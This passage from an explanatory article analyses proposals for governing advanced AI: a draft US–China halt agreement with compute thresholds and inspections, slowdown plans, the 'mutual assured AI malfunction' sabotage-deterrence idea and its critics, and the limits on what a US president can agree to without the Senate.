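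The upper threshold is one hundredth of the one in Biden's reporting order. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

Better training methods would weaken this threshold too. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in four years could achieve what takes 81 times as many today. The agreement would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable, with exceptions for specialised uses such as self-driving cars. Inspectors would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check that permitted training used only approved methods. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands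 of people have the relevant skills.

An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would run the agreement. Members would pressure violators and countries outside the agreement through export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a project. The restrictions would last until alignment research had a record of success over several years, which could take decades.

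Hidden chips are one of the draft's weak points. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers have brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents into China. If inspectors missed 1 per cent of them and someone ran those 6,600 chips together, a training run could pass the prohibited threshold in under two days. The threshold is low enough to leave some margin, because the same chips would need about six months to reach the 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order, which would give intelligence agencies a better chance of finding them.

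A government could also break the agreement openly. Because the draft leaves existing chips in place, a country that expelled the inspectors could begin a large training run almost at once. Destroying the chips would delay such a run far longer but would take away the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would also give up the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and would create powers that an authoritarian government might abuse. They consider a private race to superintelligence more likely to end in tyranny, but that argument is persuasive only to a reader who expects superintelligence soon.

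The plan is also weaker now than when it was written. The draft controls training but mostly not the use of finished models, and according to its text, this would not be enough once AI could do much of the work of AI research. Amodei says that such automation is now under way, so a government adopting the draft today would probably also have to limit how companies use their existing models.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" of 2026 is meant to avoid the disasters in its *AI 2027* scenario. It also relies on a deal between the United States and China, but one meant to slow development and keep it under control, not to stop it for decades. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had used the same name in 2025 for a strong international agreement that might allow ten years for safety work. Governments might accept a slowdown more readily than a halt because they would give up fewer benefits, but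 a slowdown would be harder to verify. Any large new training run would violate a halt, while under a slowdown inspectors would have to judge whether a permitted run had gone too far, which would require seeing much more of what each company was doing.

### Sabotage as an alternative to agreement

Governments that don't trust inspections might threaten each other instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argue that any major power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain overwhelming superiority. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then attack power supplies and finally bomb data centers. If every state expected this, none would make a bid for dominance. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the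 nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already exists to some extent.

The strategy is attractive because it requires no signed agreement or foreign inspectors. Data centers are large, fragile and easy to find. The strategy would also make sabotage somewhat less dangerous by having governments build data centers away from cities and explain in advance what they would attack.

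However, this scheme requires a country to strike before its rival succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence lets it wait until it is attacked. The country must therefore know how close its rival is. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, calls this an observability problem, since spies who watch data centers could miss a breakthrough in software. Players in RAND's "Cyber Surprise" exercise had the same difficulty. Supporters reply that AI companies are so poorly protected that foreign spies can probably see a great deal. If so, better security against theft would make this kind of deterrence less reliable.

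Escalation is the other main objection. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND criticised the proposal's comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that the proposal could destabilise a crisis. A government whose data center exploded might hit back at ordinary targets, or rebuild in secret and underground. Sabotage may also delay a program only briefly. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them within months.

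Under deterrence alone, a mistaken intelligence report could lead straight to an attack. The draft halt agreement also allows disruption as a last resort, so a government that chose inspections would not escape this danger entirely. But it would first have evidence from inspectors, a council in which to challenge that evidence, and milder penalties to try.

### What could a president sign without the Senate?

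Under the US Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Presidents make most international agreements in other ways. They can make a political promise that isn't legally binding, or sign an executive agreement that rests on their own powers or on an existing law. The 1963 hotline and the 1972 naval agreement both took effect without a Senate vote. A president could set up an AI incident channel, exchange test methods or arrange joint exercises the same way, but would have to inform Congress of any binding agreement.

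An agreement to limit AI development would need more than a president's signature. A 1961 law bars a president from committing the country to militarily significant limits on its armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress. Lawyers would dispute whether a frontier model counts as an armament, but the military already uses such models. Either way, a signature alone would not bind American companies, because the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that a president could not turn an international obligation into domestic law on his own. Foreign inspectors would also need a legal right to enter private data centers. In 1998, Congress dealt with this problem for chemical plants by letting officials seek a warrant if an owner refused an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

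A president can also withdraw from an earlier president's commitments. In 2018 Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran, which Barack Obama had made in 2015 as a political commitment. A treaty offers limited extra protection, since George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. The naval agreement outlasted both because neither side wanted its ships to collide. An AI incident channel could last for the same reason. A halt would be much more fragile, because each government would have to keep believing that stopping the race was worth more than winning it.
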